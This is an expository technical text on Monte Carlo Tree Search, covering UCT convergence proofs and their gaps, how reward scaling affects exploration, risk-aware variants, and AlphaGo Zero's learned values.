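Crazy Stone won the 10th KGS computer Go tournament ahead of eight other programs. Coulom called the result spectacular but thought luck had played a large part, because the tournament had only six rounds. He therefore ran matches of 100 games on a 9×9 board against Bouzy's program Indigo and against GNU Go, a free program that relied on Go knowledge.

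| Crazy Stone's time per game | Opponent | Games won by Crazy Stone |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Indigo (8 minutes) | 61% |
| 4 minutes | GNU Go | 25% |
| 8 minutes | GNU Go | 32% |
| 16 minutes | GNU Go | 36% |

Coulom took the win over Indigo as a good sign for his search method, but warned that the programs differed in other ways. Indigo chose candidate moves using Go knowledge and used patterns in its simulations. Crazy Stone lost most of its games against GNU Go, even though it had far more time than the roughly 22 seconds per game that GNU Go needed. It usually lost through long tactical sequences that GNU Go found easily, and won by evaluating the whole board better.

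Coulom also concluded that the program got stronger with more time, but the rise in its win rate from 25 to 36 per cent could be chance. He labels margins of about ±4 to ±5 percentage points as 95 per cent confidence intervals, but with 100 games those are the sizes of one standard error, so the real intervals are about twice as wide. The win over Indigo is still statistically significant, though only barely, with an interval of roughly 51 to 71 per cent.

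The program improved quickly after this. Coulom later reported that it won the gold medal for 9×9 Go at the 11th Computer Olympiad, and his web page for the paper mentions many further improvements to the algorithm.

### Why the rewards drift

Crazy Stone's formulas came from experiments, and no theorem guaranteed that the program would find the best move. Coulom noted that the mathematics of bandit problems, which seemed a natural source for such a theorem, assumes that each arm's rewards keep the same distribution. Inside a tree, the distribution changes as the search gathers results.

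Suppose a move leads to a position with two continuations, worth 0.8 and 0.2 to the player. While the search tries both equally often, the move's average reward is 0.5. The average drifts up to 0.74 by the time the better continuation has had 90 per cent of the visits. *Beyond Expected Values* (2026) calls this kind of drift "endogenous to the search". Since it comes only from the estimates further down the tree, it should die out as those estimates settle, and a proof of convergence has to show that it does.

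Kocsis and Szepesvári set out to prove this for UCT. Their main theorem covers problems that end after $D$ steps, with rewards between 0 and 1 and with the exploration bonus multiplied by $D$. It makes two claims about a search with $n$ simulations:

- The expected average at the root differs from the optimal value by an amount of order $\ln n / n$.
- The probability of choosing a wrong move at the root falls to zero, at least as fast as some power of $1/n$.

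The proof works upward from the bottom of the tree. A tree with one decision is an ordinary bandit problem, so the results of Auer and colleagues apply. For a deeper tree, suppose the theorem already holds for every subtree below the root. The averages of the root's children then converge and rarely stray far from their expected values. Kocsis and Szepesvári argued that UCB1 still works with arms that behave this way, and that the root's average then behaves the same way, so the argument can be repeated one level higher.

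Their experiments supported the theorem. They built random game trees in which each move has a hidden number and the sum along the path decides the winner. UCT's error rate fell towards zero both in trees with two moves per position and a depth of 20 and in trees with eight moves per position and a depth of 8. The number of simulations it needed was about the same as the number of endings alpha-beta had to examine. Alpha-beta is a form of minimax search that skips branches that cannot affect the result. Plain Monte Carlo search, which samples all moves equally, kept choosing wrong moves at a substantial rate however long it ran, as it would with the trap.

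### The gap in the proof

*Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Shah, Xie and Xu, 2019) showed that the 2006 proof was incomplete. The proof's step from one level of the tree to the next needs large deviations from the expected result to be exponentially unlikely, as Hoeffding's inequality guarantees for independent rewards. For this, the detailed version of the proof used a lemma that requires a form of independence between successive results. Results in a tree lack that independence because the search chooses each continuation based on earlier results.

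A better proof of the same step may not exist. Shah and colleagues cite Audibert and others, who showed that even with ordinary slot machines, UCB's regret does not concentrate exponentially. A gambler can have bad luck with the best machine early on, and the bonus grows so slowly that he then keeps playing a worse one for a long time. This is rare, but more common than an exponential bound would allow.

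Shah and colleagues therefore assumed less about the arms. For an arm with long-run mean $\mu$ and average $\bar{X}_s$ after $s$ plays, they require only a polynomial bound:

$$P\left(s\bar{X}_s - s\mu \ge s^{\eta} z\right) \le \frac{\beta}{z^{\xi}}$$

and the same for deviations in the other direction. Here $\beta$, $\xi$ and $\eta$ are constants and $z$ is any number from 1 upwards. Doubling $z$ divides the bound by $2^{\xi}$, whereas an exponential bound would shrink much faster.

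The new bonus follows in the same way as the UCB1 bonus. An average that is too high by $c$ corresponds to $z = c\,s^{1-\eta}$. Setting the bound equal to a small error probability $t^{-\alpha}$, where $t$ is the number of visits to the parent node, gives

$$\frac{\beta}{(c\,s^{1-\eta})^{\xi}} = t^{-\alpha} \quad\Rightarrow\quad c = \frac{\beta^{1/\xi}\, t^{\alpha/\xi}}{s^{1-\eta}}$$

With $\eta = 1/2$ and $\alpha/\xi = 1/4$, the values that give the best rate in their theorem, the bonus is proportional to

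$$\frac{t^{1/4}}{s^{1/2}}$$

The polynomial bonus replaces the logarithm in UCB1 with a power of $t$, so the program returns to neglected moves more often. For a move with 100 visits, the UCB1 bonus rises from 0.43 to 0.53 as the parent's visits increase from 10,000 to a million. The polynomial bonus, leaving out its constant, rises from 1.0 to 3.2.

Shah and colleagues proved that if every arm meets the polynomial condition, so does the average at the node above, with different constants. This lets them work up the tree level by level. For a search of fixed depth $H$ with discount factor $\gamma$, the expected estimate after $n$ simulations differs from the optimal value by at most

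$$\gamma^{H}\varepsilon_0 + O\left(n^{-1/2}\right)$$

where $\varepsilon_0$ is the largest error in the values that the program assigns at the bottom of the tree. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a depth of 20, about 12 per cent of that error can remain however long the search runs. The second part shrinks with more simulations, but halving it takes four times as many. The proof assumes that each action has only one possible next state, and that one action is strictly best at each node.

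### Was the original claim wrong?

The claimed convergence rate of $\ln n / n$ was an error, and the repaired algorithm has a guarantee of only $1/\sqrt{n}$ (Chang, 2024, *On the Convergence Rate of MCTS for the Optimal Value Estimation*). After 10,000 simulations, ignoring constants, these rates give 0.0009 and 0.01. Despite the gap in the original proof, Chang thinks ordinary UCT probably still converges eventually, but only sketches the argument. UCT's exploration bonus keeps it from permanently abandoning any move, so it tries every move at every reachable node infinitely often, and one could then argue for convergence from the bottom of the tree upward.

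*Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2024) describes logarithmic bonuses as insufficient to prove convergence. The work of Shah and colleagues supports the narrower conclusion that the 2006 proof fails and that its exponential bounds are probably out of reach. Later theoretical work has mostly used polynomial bonuses anyway, including *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), which covers planning for users who want to avoid risk. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, already used a polynomial bonus proportional to $\sqrt{t}/s$, though for practical reasons.

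### Adding chance events

Many problems have chance events, such as dice rolls, that the proof of Shah and colleagues leaves out. Cömer, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions*, extended the proof to actions that can lead to several next states with fixed probabilities. In each step, the bandit rule chooses an action, and the next state is then drawn at random. Since the draws are independent, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the number of visits to each next state can stray from its expected value. The average for the action therefore meets the polynomial condition, and the rest of the earlier proof applies.

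Cömer and colleagues also tested the search on FrozenLake, a small grid game in which the player may slip on the ice. At a square next to the goal, the regret shrank and varied less across ten runs as the number of simulations grew. But to set the constants as the theorem requires, a user has to estimate the gap between the best and second-best actions, which is usually unknown before the search.

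Auger, Couëtoux and Teytaud (2013), in *Continuous Upper Confidence Trees with Polynomial Exploration*, had already proved convergence for random transitions, even with infinitely many states and actions. Their algorithm also uses a polynomial bonus and adds new actions and outcomes gradually. But the bound on its error after $n$ simulations shrinks only as $n^{-1/(10d)}$ for a tree of depth $d$, so halving this bound at depth 10 takes $2^{100}$ times as many simulations.

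The latest extension concerns games in which different sequences of moves lead to the same position. *Graph-Based Stochastic Power-UCT* (2026) describes a search that stores each such position once, so that all paths to it share their results. The paper also gives the first proof that this kind of search converges when moves have random outcomes.

### How long the limit can take

A guarantee for infinitely many simulations may be a poor guide to the first million. Coquelin and Munos (2007) showed this in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* with a simple game of $D$ steps. At each step the player can stop and collect a reward, or continue. With $D = 5$, stopping at the first step pays 0.8, and stopping at the later steps pays 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. A player who continues all five times gets 1.

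The best plan is always to continue, but the early results point the other way. At every node on the path, stopping looks better than continuing by at least $1/D$ until the search has found the final reward. Only the exploration bonus can make up the difference. If the node after "continue" has had $m$ visits and its parent has had $M$, the UCB1 bonus must be at least $1/D$, which means

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln M}{m}} \ge \frac{1}{D} \quad\Rightarrow\quad M \ge \exp\left(\frac{m}{2D^2}\right)$$

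This applies at every level, so the exponentials are nested. With $D = 10$, a node with 2,000 visits needs a parent with at least 22,000, and the node above that needs more than 10<sup>47</sup>.

A polynomial bonus helps, but not enough. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrects an oversight in the original calculation and shows that with the bonus $t^{1/4}/s^{1/2}$, the search needs at least 2<sup>1024</sup> simulations to find the best ending at depth 25. Breadth-first search, which goes through the whole tree level by level, needs about 34 million steps (2<sup>25</sup>). The rule in AlphaGo and its successors does just as badly if nothing guides it towards the right moves in advance.

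This bonus has the same form as the one in Shah and colleagues' theorem. The two results are compatible because the theorem's constants can depend on the tree and can be enormous. Chang reconstructs part of the hidden factor as the depth times the number of actions, divided by the square of the smallest gap between the best choice and the next best. For 15 steps, two actions and a gap of 0.1, this is 3,000. The bound then falls below 0.1 only after 900 million simulations, although the actual error may be much smaller.

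The game of stopping and continuing is an extreme case, and a program could avoid the delay by never visiting the same ending twice. Coquelin and Munos also proposed a bonus that grows exponentially with the remaining depth. This protects the search against such traps but makes it sample all moves almost equally for a long time, even in easy trees where UCT would quickly find the right branch.

Domshlak and Feldman (2013), in *To UCT, or not to UCT?*, consider the long delay mostly a theoretical worry, since UCT improves its estimates from the first simulation. But they argue that people adopted UCT largely because others had, and that successful programs owed more to additional techniques than to UCT itself. The Go program MoGo, for instance, worked best with no exploration bonus once it had a method for sharing results between related positions. They recommend their own algorithm, BRUE,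 which explores and estimates values in separate parts of each simulation. The expected loss from its final choice shrinks exponentially with time, whereas UCT's shrinks only polynomially.

In some newer uses of MCTS, each evaluation takes so many resources that the search can run only a few. *Exploit More, Explore Smarter for Budget-Constrained Agentic Search* (2026) studies searches limited to tens to hundreds of evaluations, far too few for UCT's guarantees to be meaningful. Within that limit, the standard exploration bonus spreads the search over a wide, shallow tree, and promising candidates never get the long series of refinements they need.

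### Rewards within fixed limits

These convergence proofs all require numerical rewards within fixed limits. The limits are 0 and 1 for Kocsis and Szepesvári, and $-R$ and $R$ for Cömer and colleagues, where $R$ can be any fixed number. Crazy Stone's scores would qualify because the size of the board limits how many points a player can win by.

If rewards have no limits, a few simulations may give almost no information about a move's average reward. A reward of 1,000,000 that occurs once in 100,000 games adds 10 to the average, but a program that plays 1,000 games has a 99 per cent chance of never encountering it. If the program is given the size of the largest possible reward, it can make its exploration bonus large enough to allow for such cases.

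The proofs also take the reward as given. *Self-Correcting RAG* (2026) uses MCTS to build a language model's answer from retrieved documents, and a second model scores how well the documents support each answer. Its convergence theorem relies on the 2006 proof, including its logarithmic regret bound. Even if that proof were sound, it would guarantee only that the search finds the answer the second model scores highest. To conclude that this answer is also the best supported, the theorem has to assume that the second model is "an approximate oracle of truth".

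## What does the search need from its reward numbers?

In the example with Black's moves A, B and C, a win counted as 1 and a loss as 0. The programmer could also have used 11 and 10, which would make no difference to the search, or 100 and 0, which would ruin it. We can see why by looking again at what each step of a round does with the number.

### Reading and storing one result

Selection uses stored statistics and expansion ignores rewards, so a new reward first matters when a simulation ends and the program passes the result up the tree. This only works if each simulation produces a score by itself. If the program has only a judge who can tell which of two games went better, it has nothing to record after one simulation, because an ordinary round follows a single path and, as Joppen and Fürnkranz point out, a comparison needs two outcomes. If rewards come at several steps, the program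 also has to add them up, which it can't do with grades such as "good" and "fair". Games where only the final position earns a reward don't require this addition.

The search then adds the result to the statistics of every node on the path, where it is combined with results from other rounds and branches, so all the results must be on the same scale. Suppose a judge marks outcomes out of ten and becomes two points stricter halfway through the search. Two equally good moves each score 7 before the change and 5 after it, but one gets 80 of its 100 visits in the first half and the other gets only 20. Their averages are 6.6 and 5.4, so the search ranks the first move higher only because more of its visits came early.

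A program can also cause this problem without a judge. Joppen and Fürnkranz describe a variant of MCTS that rescales each reward using the lowest and highest rewards the node has received so far. If these are 2 and 4, a reward of 3 enters the average as 0.5. After a reward of 10, another 3 enters as 0.125, but the earlier 0.5 stays in the average.

Selection compares only the children of one node, so if the search only had to select, each node could have its own scale. Scores that rate a candidate relative to its parent would be good enough for this local choice. But results also have to count further up the tree, and the program can't simply average these relative scores at the root.

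### Adding a constant or changing the unit

After ten simulations, A had 4 wins in 6 visits, B had 1 in 3 and C had 0 in 1. The table shows their UCB1 indices with different numbers for a loss and a win.

| Loss / win | Index of A | Index of B | Index of C | Program picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 1 | 1.54 | 1.57 | 2.15 | C |
| 10 / 11 | 11.54 | 11.57 | 12.15 | C |
| 0 / 100 | 67.54 | 34.57 | 2.15 | A |
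| 0 / 0.01 | 0.88 | 1.24 | 2.15 | C |

Adding 10 to every result raises all the indices by 10 and leaves their order unchanged.

When a win is worth 100, the averages differ by dozens of points while the bonuses are still around 1 or 2, so the search becomes greedy. If A keeps winning two thirds of its games, C's bonus takes about 10<sup>965</sup> rounds to make up the difference, so in practice the search never tries C again after one lost game.

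When a win is worth 0.01, the averages hardly affect the program's choice. It picks C because C has the fewest visits, and it will keep picking whichever move has the fewest. The two moves that win 60 and 40 per cent of their simulations get about 9,690 and 310 of 10,000 visits when a win is worth 1, but about 5,165 and 4,835 when a win is worth 0.01. When a win is worth 100, nearly all the visits can go to the worse move. This happens if the better move loses its first simulation and the worse one wins, which leaves the program stuck like the gambler on machine B.

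Changing the exploration constant by the same factor as the rewards repairs both cases. If the programmer multiplies every reward by $a$ and adds $b$, and also multiplies the constant $C$ by $a$, the new index is

$$a\bar{X}_j + b + aC\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_j}} = a\left(\bar{X}_j + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_j}}\right) + b$$

For any positive $a$, this keeps the moves in the same order. Multiplying the rewards by 100 without changing the constant therefore has the same effect as dividing the constant by 100.

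Adding a constant to the rewards is harmless only if every simulation receives it the same number of times. A robot that gets −1 for each step until it finds the exit will look for a short route. If the programmer adds 1 to each step's reward, every route totals 0 and the robot has no reason to leave. *Investigating Scale Independent UCT Exploration Factor Strategies* (Schmöcker, Schnell and Dockhorn, 2025) therefore treats such additions as neutral only in problems with a fixed number of steps.

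### When every result is the same

If all simulations end with the same reward, the averages are equal and only the bonuses differ. The program then spreads its visits evenly, whether that reward is 0 or 0.9. In a tree with four moves per position, a million rounds fill only about ten levels.

The search needs rewards that differ among the outcomes it actually encounters. Joppen and colleagues describe a navigation task in which the only reward comes at the goal. If no simulation reaches the goal, the program never gets any feedback to improve its estimates, even though the rewards are perfectly accurate and on a single scale.

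### Knowing the range

The UCB1 bonus came from Hoeffding's inequality for rewards between 0 and 1. For rewards between $a$ and $b$, the inequality becomes

$$P\left(\bar{X} \le \mu - c\right) \le e^{-2sc^2/(b-a)^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $n^{-4}$, as before, gives a bonus of

$$c = (b-a)\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_j}}$$

The bonus has to grow with the width of the range. This is also why, in their theorem, Kocsis and Szepesvári multiplied the bonus by the number of steps $D$, because $D$ rewards between 0 and 1 can add up to anything from 0 to $D$.

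In chess or Go the programmer knows the range of scores, but in many other problems the scores have arbitrary sizes. Schmöcker and colleagues tested 28 games and planning problems with scores of one to four digits. They compared UCT with a fixed constant against 11 ways of setting the constant during the search. The best single fixed value was 16, a compromise that suits none of the games with small scores. In Numbers Race, where a win counts 1 and a loss −1, UCT with this constant and 2,500 simulations per move averaged −0.62 against a standard opponent. With a constant tuned for that game, it averaged 0.97.

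The best method overall set the constant to twice the standard deviation of all the average values in the tree. If all rewards double, so does the standard deviation, and the program makes the same choices. (Coulom's formula in Crazy Stone also divided by standard deviations.) Averaged across all the problems, this method performed about 40 per cent better than the fixed constant of 16. When the researchers tuned both methods separately for each problem, the advantage shrank to 4 per cent, so most of the benefit came from not having to know the reward scale in advance.

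Some other methods handle a change of unit but not an added constant. Several earlier programs used a move's own average as its exploration constant. A move with a negative average then gets a negative bonus, and the program never visits it as long as another move has a positive average. So scoring a loss as −1 instead of 0 would be enough to break the search. Using the gap between the highest and lowest values in the tree as the constant avoids this, but a single extreme value can widen the gap.

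UCB1 also assumes that the rewards for all the moves at a node fall within the same range. *Scale-Adaptive Balancing of Exploration and Exploitation in Classical Planning* (Wissow and Asai, 2023) examines classical planning, where this assumption fails. Classical planning programs look for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, and they use a formula to estimate the remaining cost from each state. When MCTS uses these estimates as rewards, they have no known upper limit, and they may lie between 20 and 25 below one action in the tree and between 5 and 60 below another.

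An earlier planner rescaled the averages of neighbouring actions to lie between 0 and 1. Wissow and Asai showed that this is the same as multiplying every action's bonus by the gap between the highest and lowest average, so it still treats all the actions at a node as equally uncertain. They instead based each action's bonus on the standard deviation of its own results, and their planner outperformed earlier MCTS planners and the traditional method, greedy best-first search.

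A program can learn the range as it goes along, but Hadiji and Stoltz (2020), in *Adaptation to the Range in K-Armed Bandits*, proved that this leads to weaker guarantees, even for ordinary slot machines. If a gambler knows the range, rules like UCB1 have a regret of order $\ln n$ after $n$ plays on any particular set of machines, and roughly $\sqrt{n}$ in the worst case. No rule can achieve both without knowing the range. A gambler who wants to keep the worst-case guarantee at $\sqrt{n}$ has to accept regret of order $\sqrt{n}$ on every set of machines that includes an inferior one. For 10,000 plays, ignoring constants, this raises the regret on such a set from about 9 to 100.

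The proof relies on rare, very large rewards like the one in the million-point example above. A machine that looks worse may have a jackpot that makes it the better choice. A gambler who knows the highest possible payoff needs to check for such a jackpot only rarely, but one who doesn't know it has to go back to the machine much more often. Hadiji and Stoltz note that only an unknown upper limit causes this difficulty. A gambler who knows the highest possible payoff but not the lowest can still keep regret to order $\ln n$.

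### Jumping or standing still

The changes so far have kept the distances between rewards in proportion. Averages are much more sensitive to changes that keep only the order.

Joppen and Fürnkranz give the example of a platform game in which a character has to jump over deadly gaps to get to the right-hand side of the screen. Progress is better than standing still, and standing still is better than dying. Suppose a jump leads to progress 70 per cent of the time and to death 30 per cent of the time, while a character that stands still is certain to stay where it is. Here are two ways to turn the ranking into numbers:

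| Death | Standing still | Progress | Average for jumping | Average for standing still |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The program jumps if the middle outcome, standing still, has a reward of 0.5, but not if it has a reward of 0.8. Both rows are consistent with the ranking. More simulations would not determine which reward to use, because they only make the 0.7 more precise. The choice to jump depends on whether the programmer sets the reward for standing still above or below 0.7.

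The same thing can happen with finer scores. In another example from Joppen and Fürnkranz, one action has scored 0.1, 1 and 0.1, an average of 0.4, and another has scored 0.3, 0.35 and 0.25, an average of 0.3. If the score of 1 had been 0.5 instead, it would still be the highest of the six, but the first action's average would drop to 0.23 and the program would choose the second action.

### Expected utility

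Economists have a theory of what such numbers mean. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern studied how a person chooses between lotteries, meaning gambles with known probabilities. They proved that if the person's preferences meet a few consistency conditions, each outcome can be assigned a number, its *utility*, so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. One condition is that the preferences don't form a cycle. Another is that the choice between two lotteries doesn't change when both have the same chance of being replaced by the same third lottery.

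The preferences determine these utilities up to a positive affine change, which means multiplying all of them by the same positive number and adding the same constant. Temperature scales work the same way. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and units, but if the temperature difference between Monday and Tuesday equals the difference between Thursday and Friday on one scale, it does on the other too.

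Distances between utilities also have a meaning. If death has a utility of 0 and progress a utility of 1, a utility of 0.8 for standing still means that the player finds it exactly as good as a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of progress and a 20 per cent chance of death. A player with this utility should refuse a jump that succeeds only 70 per cent of the time. But the ranking of the three outcomes doesn't determine this number, so someone has to supply it.

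MCTS requires more of its reward numbers than von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory does. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change how their averages rank. But the effect of the exploration bonus also depends on the unit of reward, which the theory leaves open.

Programmers may choose the missing distances between outcomes without any particular gamble in mind. In their video game experiments, Joppen and Fürnkranz wanted winning to matter more than points, and MCTS needed a single number that combined both. They scaled the points to lie between 0 and ⅓, then added nothing for a lost game, ⅓ for a game still in progress and ⅔ for a won game. When points are equal, a game in progress is exactly halfway between a loss and a win, so the program will risk it only for a better than even chance of winning. Joppen and Fürnkranz call this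 mapping obvious and straightforward, but they add that MCTS would give different results with another one.

### Why win-or-lose games hide the problem

Go programs had no such trouble with wins and losses, because with only two outcomes the ranking is enough. Suppose a loss scores $a$, a win scores any higher number $b$, and a move wins with probability $p$. Its average is

$$a + (b-a)\,p$$

This always increases with $p$, so every choice of $a$ and $b$ puts the moves in the same order. Any two codings that preserve the ranking differ only by a positive affine transformation. Because there is only one distance between rewards, the programmer cannot get the relative distances wrong, but still has to match the exploration constant to $b - a$.

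With three outcomes, one number is open, namely the position of the middle outcome between the other two:

$$\frac{u_{\text{middle}} - u_{\text{worst}}}{u_{\text{best}} - u_{\text{worst}}}$$

It is 0.5 and 0.8 in the two versions of the platform game. Each further outcome adds another open number.

When a game can end in a draw, the choice of reward numbers can change which move the program picks. Scoring a win, a draw and a loss as 1, ½ and 0 is equivalent to scoring them as 1, 0 and −1, because the draw is halfway in both cases. But Joppen and Fürnkranz mention that people often set a loss to −0.5 to encourage learning. Suppose one move always draws, while another wins 40 per cent of its games and loses the rest. With a loss at −1, the risky move averages −0.2 and the program takes the draw. With a loss at −0.5, the risky move averages 0.1 and the program picks it. Neither setting is wrong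 in itself, since a draw may be almost as bad as a loss in a tournament where only first place matters.

Scores in points have the same effect. Suppose one Go move wins by 1 point for certain, and another wins by 30 points with probability 0.6 and loses by 10 with probability 0.4. A program that averages points, as Crazy Stone did in 2006, gets 1 for the safe move and 14 for the risky one, so it chooses the risky one. A program that counts only wins gets 1 and 0.6, so it chooses the safe one. Discounting can create extra outcomes even in a win-or-lose game, because it gives early and late wins different values.

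### Cowardly play

Joppen and Fürnkranz report that other researchers have called MCTS "cowardly" because it often stands still in situations like the one in the platform game. It can stand still for two reasons.

A small sample can make the average reward misleading. Suppose standing still scores 0.5, which makes jumping the better choice on average. If the program simulates only five jumps, there is a 16 per cent chance that at least three will end in death, bringing the average below 0.5. With 50 simulated jumps, the chance of an average below 0.5 is well under 1 per cent. The simulations can also underestimate the value of jumping, because random play after a successful landing may walk the character into the next gap.

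The other reason is the choice of numbers. If standing still scores 0.8, the program will avoid the jump even with unlimited simulations. Whether that is too cautious depends on what the numbers stand for. A player with spare lives should probably jump, but for a real robot at the edge of a ditch, a 30 per cent chance of destruction may be a good reason to stay put.

One attempt to make MCTS bolder, called MIXMAX, replaces the average with a mixture of the average and the highest reward so far:

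$$Q \cdot \text{highest reward} + (1-Q) \cdot \text{average reward}$$

Here $Q$ is a number between 0 and 1. Earlier researchers had found that setting it to 0.25 gave more human-like play. At that setting, the jump is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.775, which is still less than 0.8, so the character doesn't move. It jumps when $Q$ is above ⅓.

Joppen and Fürnkranz warn that one lucky result can have too much influence in this formula. With $Q$ at 0.25, a jump that kills the character 99 times in 100 still gets a value of about 0.26, so the program will choose the jump if standing still scores only 0.2. In their tests on seven video games with four budgets each, MIXMAX had an average rank of 4.7 among five programs, while plain MCTS had 2.5. In the game Chase, the player catches fleeing animals, but an animal that finds a caught one starts chasing the player. At the largest budget, MIXMAX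 won 37.5 per cent of its games of Chase and plain MCTS won 80 per cent.

Joppen and Fürnkranz's remedy is to rank outcomes instead of averaging scores. They concede that one can change their example so that MCTS makes the right choice and the ranking method doesn't.

### Using something other than the average

Researchers have also replaced the average to make a search more cautious. *Beyond Expected Values* compares an action that always returns 5 with one that returns 10 or 0 with equal probability. Both average 5, so a program that stores only averages can't distinguish them, but the difference may be crucial for a driver or a hospital.

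The paper's two algorithms use the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which is the average of the worst fraction $\tau$ of results. With $\tau = 0.2$, the CVaR is 5 for the certain return and 0 for the gamble. With $\tau = 1$, it is the ordinary average of all results.

Changing $\tau$ can change the decision in the platform game even when the rewards stay the same. Suppose death, standing still and progress score 0, 0.5 and 1. For $\tau = 0.6$, the worst 60 per cent of jumps consists of the 30 per cent that end in death and another 30 per cent that succeed, so the CVaR of jumping is 0.5, the same as for standing still. A planner with a lower $\tau$ stands still, and one with a higher $\tau$ jumps.

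To compute the CVaR, a program has to store how often each result has followed an action, not just an average and a count. In tests on five problems with a safe and a risky option, the two algorithms had better worst-case results than planners based on averages, which repeatedly chose branches with a high average but occasional disasters. In a maze with a guard, for example, these planners tended to take the short path past the guard. As expected, they remained competitive on average return.

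*Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* uses a different measure. It works with costs, so lower numbers are better, and rates an action with random cost $z$ by its *entropic risk*:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta z}\right]$$

The exponential gives high costs more weight, and this extra weight grows with $\beta$. When $\beta$ is close to 0, the measure is close to the ordinary average.

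If death has a cost of 1, standing still 0.5 and progress 0, then standing still has a risk of 0.5 for any $\beta$. The jump has a risk of 0.42 with $\beta = 1$ and 0.88 with $\beta = 10$, so a planner switches from jumping to standing still when $\beta$ reaches about 1.7. Multiplying all the costs by 10 while keeping $\beta$ at 1 has the same effect as raising $\beta$ to 10, so it also makes the planner switch to standing still. The choice of unit therefore matters more here than in UCT. A larger exploration constant can't correct for it, because changing the unit affects which action is best and not just how the program searches for it.

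The paper also notes that minimising the entropic risk is the same as minimising the average of $e^{\beta z}$, since the logarithm doesn't change the order. So a programmer can get the same preferences by recoding the total cost of each simulation and running an ordinary search that averages. The experiments compared both approaches on a simulated robot packing groceries, which could crush fragile items or spill liquids. In 500 episodes, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 25 reduced accidents from 40 to 7 with the new algorithm and from 40 to 5 with recoded costs. The difference between 7 and 5 is well within the margin of error.

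These results show that the search can use statistics other than the average, and that choosing a statistic is partly the same decision as choosing the reward numbers. But the search still needs absolute rewards, because CVaR and entropic risk both require a score for every outcome and depend on how far apart the scores are.

The ordinary average has a practical advantage over CVaR because a program can calculate a node's average from its children's averages and visit counts, but can't calculate CVaR this way. The algorithms in *Beyond Expected Values* average the children's CVaRs as they move up the tree, which generally gives a different value from the CVaR of all the results together.

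### What a tree search can do without

Wissow and Asai treat the scores of all the leaves below a node as a dataset, and backpropagation as an efficient way to keep some statistic of that dataset up to date. MCTS normally keeps the average. Greedy best-first search keeps the minimum, because it always extends the leaf estimated to be closest to the goal. Only the order of the estimates matters, so it would extend the same leaf if estimates of 3, 5 and 20 became 1, 2 and 3. Minimax search also uses only the order, since it takes the highest or lowest value at each level.

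The minimum and maximum don't reflect how often each outcome occurs, so they are of little use for the jump, whose best result is progress and whose worst is death. The median is a compromise that takes some account of frequency. More than half of the jumps end in progress, so the median jump is better than standing still whatever numbers the programmer chooses. This would still be true if 49 per cent of the jumps were fatal, so discarding the distances between rewards loses much of the information about risk.

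The table shows whether a program's choice stays the same under different changes to the rewards. In each case, the program has already run its simulations, and the same change applies to every result.

| Change to the rewards | Highest average | UCB1 with a fixed constant | Best minimum, maximum or median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a constant | same | same | same |
| Multiplying by a positive number | same | may change | same |
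| Any recoding that keeps the order | may change | may change | same |

The standard MCTS algorithm requires absolute reward, as is usually stated, because it averages scores and adds a UCB1 bonus. Tree search in general does not require it. A program can store positions in a tree, keep a statistic for each one and extend the promising branches further without averaging anything. If the statistic depends only on order, ordered grades can replace numerical rewards.

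Even the minimum and the median need a grade for each outcome, and a judge who only compares pairs doesn't give grades. To use such a judge, a programmer has to change the round so that it either produces two outcomes to compare or keeps an earlier outcome to compare with the new one.

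## Where does the reward come from, and what if there is none?

A Go program can always get a reward by playing a simulation to the end and applying the rules. But the winner of a random game is weak evidence about a position, so the strongest programs evaluate positions with a neural network that has learned from the results of many earlier games. For tasks with no rules that determine a winner, the programmer has to produce the reward some other way.

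### Learned values in AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined a neural network's evaluations with fast simulated games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, dropped the simulations (DeepMind, 2017). *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a single network that takes a board position and returns a probability for every move and a value $v$ between −1 and 1 that predicts who will win. When the search reaches a leaf, it runs the network once, stores the move probabilities, and passes $v$ up the tree in place of a game result.

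The move probabilities also change the selection rule. At each node the program picks the move with the highest

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the move's average value, $P$ is the probability the network assigned to it, $N(s,a)$ is its visit count, the sum is the total number of visits to all moves at the node, and $c$ is a constant. This rule is a variant of PUCT, short for "predictor upper confidence tree". It gives a large bonus to moves with a high network probability and few visits.

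In the earlier example, moves A, B and C had 4 wins in 6 visits, 1 in 3 and 0 in 1, and UCB1 picked C. With $c = 1$ and network probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the PUCT indices are 0.89, 0.57 and 0.32, so the program picks A. If the network gives C a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, the indices are 0.71, 0.41 and 1.26, and the program picks C. Unlike UCB1, PUCT gives untried moves a finite index, so the program can leave most of the 200 or so legal moves in a Go position untried.

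To train the network, AlphaGo Zero played against itself, using 1,600 simulations for each move. At the end of each game the rules determined the winner, and the program stored the result with every position as $z = +1$ or $z = -1$, from the side of the player to move. Training then adjusted the network to reduce

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \ln p_a$$

plus a small penalty that keeps the network's weights from growing too large. The first term pulls the value towards the actual result. If the network predicted 0.4 and the player won, the term is 0.36, but if the player lost, it is 1.96. The second term pulls the network's move probabilities $p_a$ towards $\pi_a$, the probabilities that the search derived from its visit counts.

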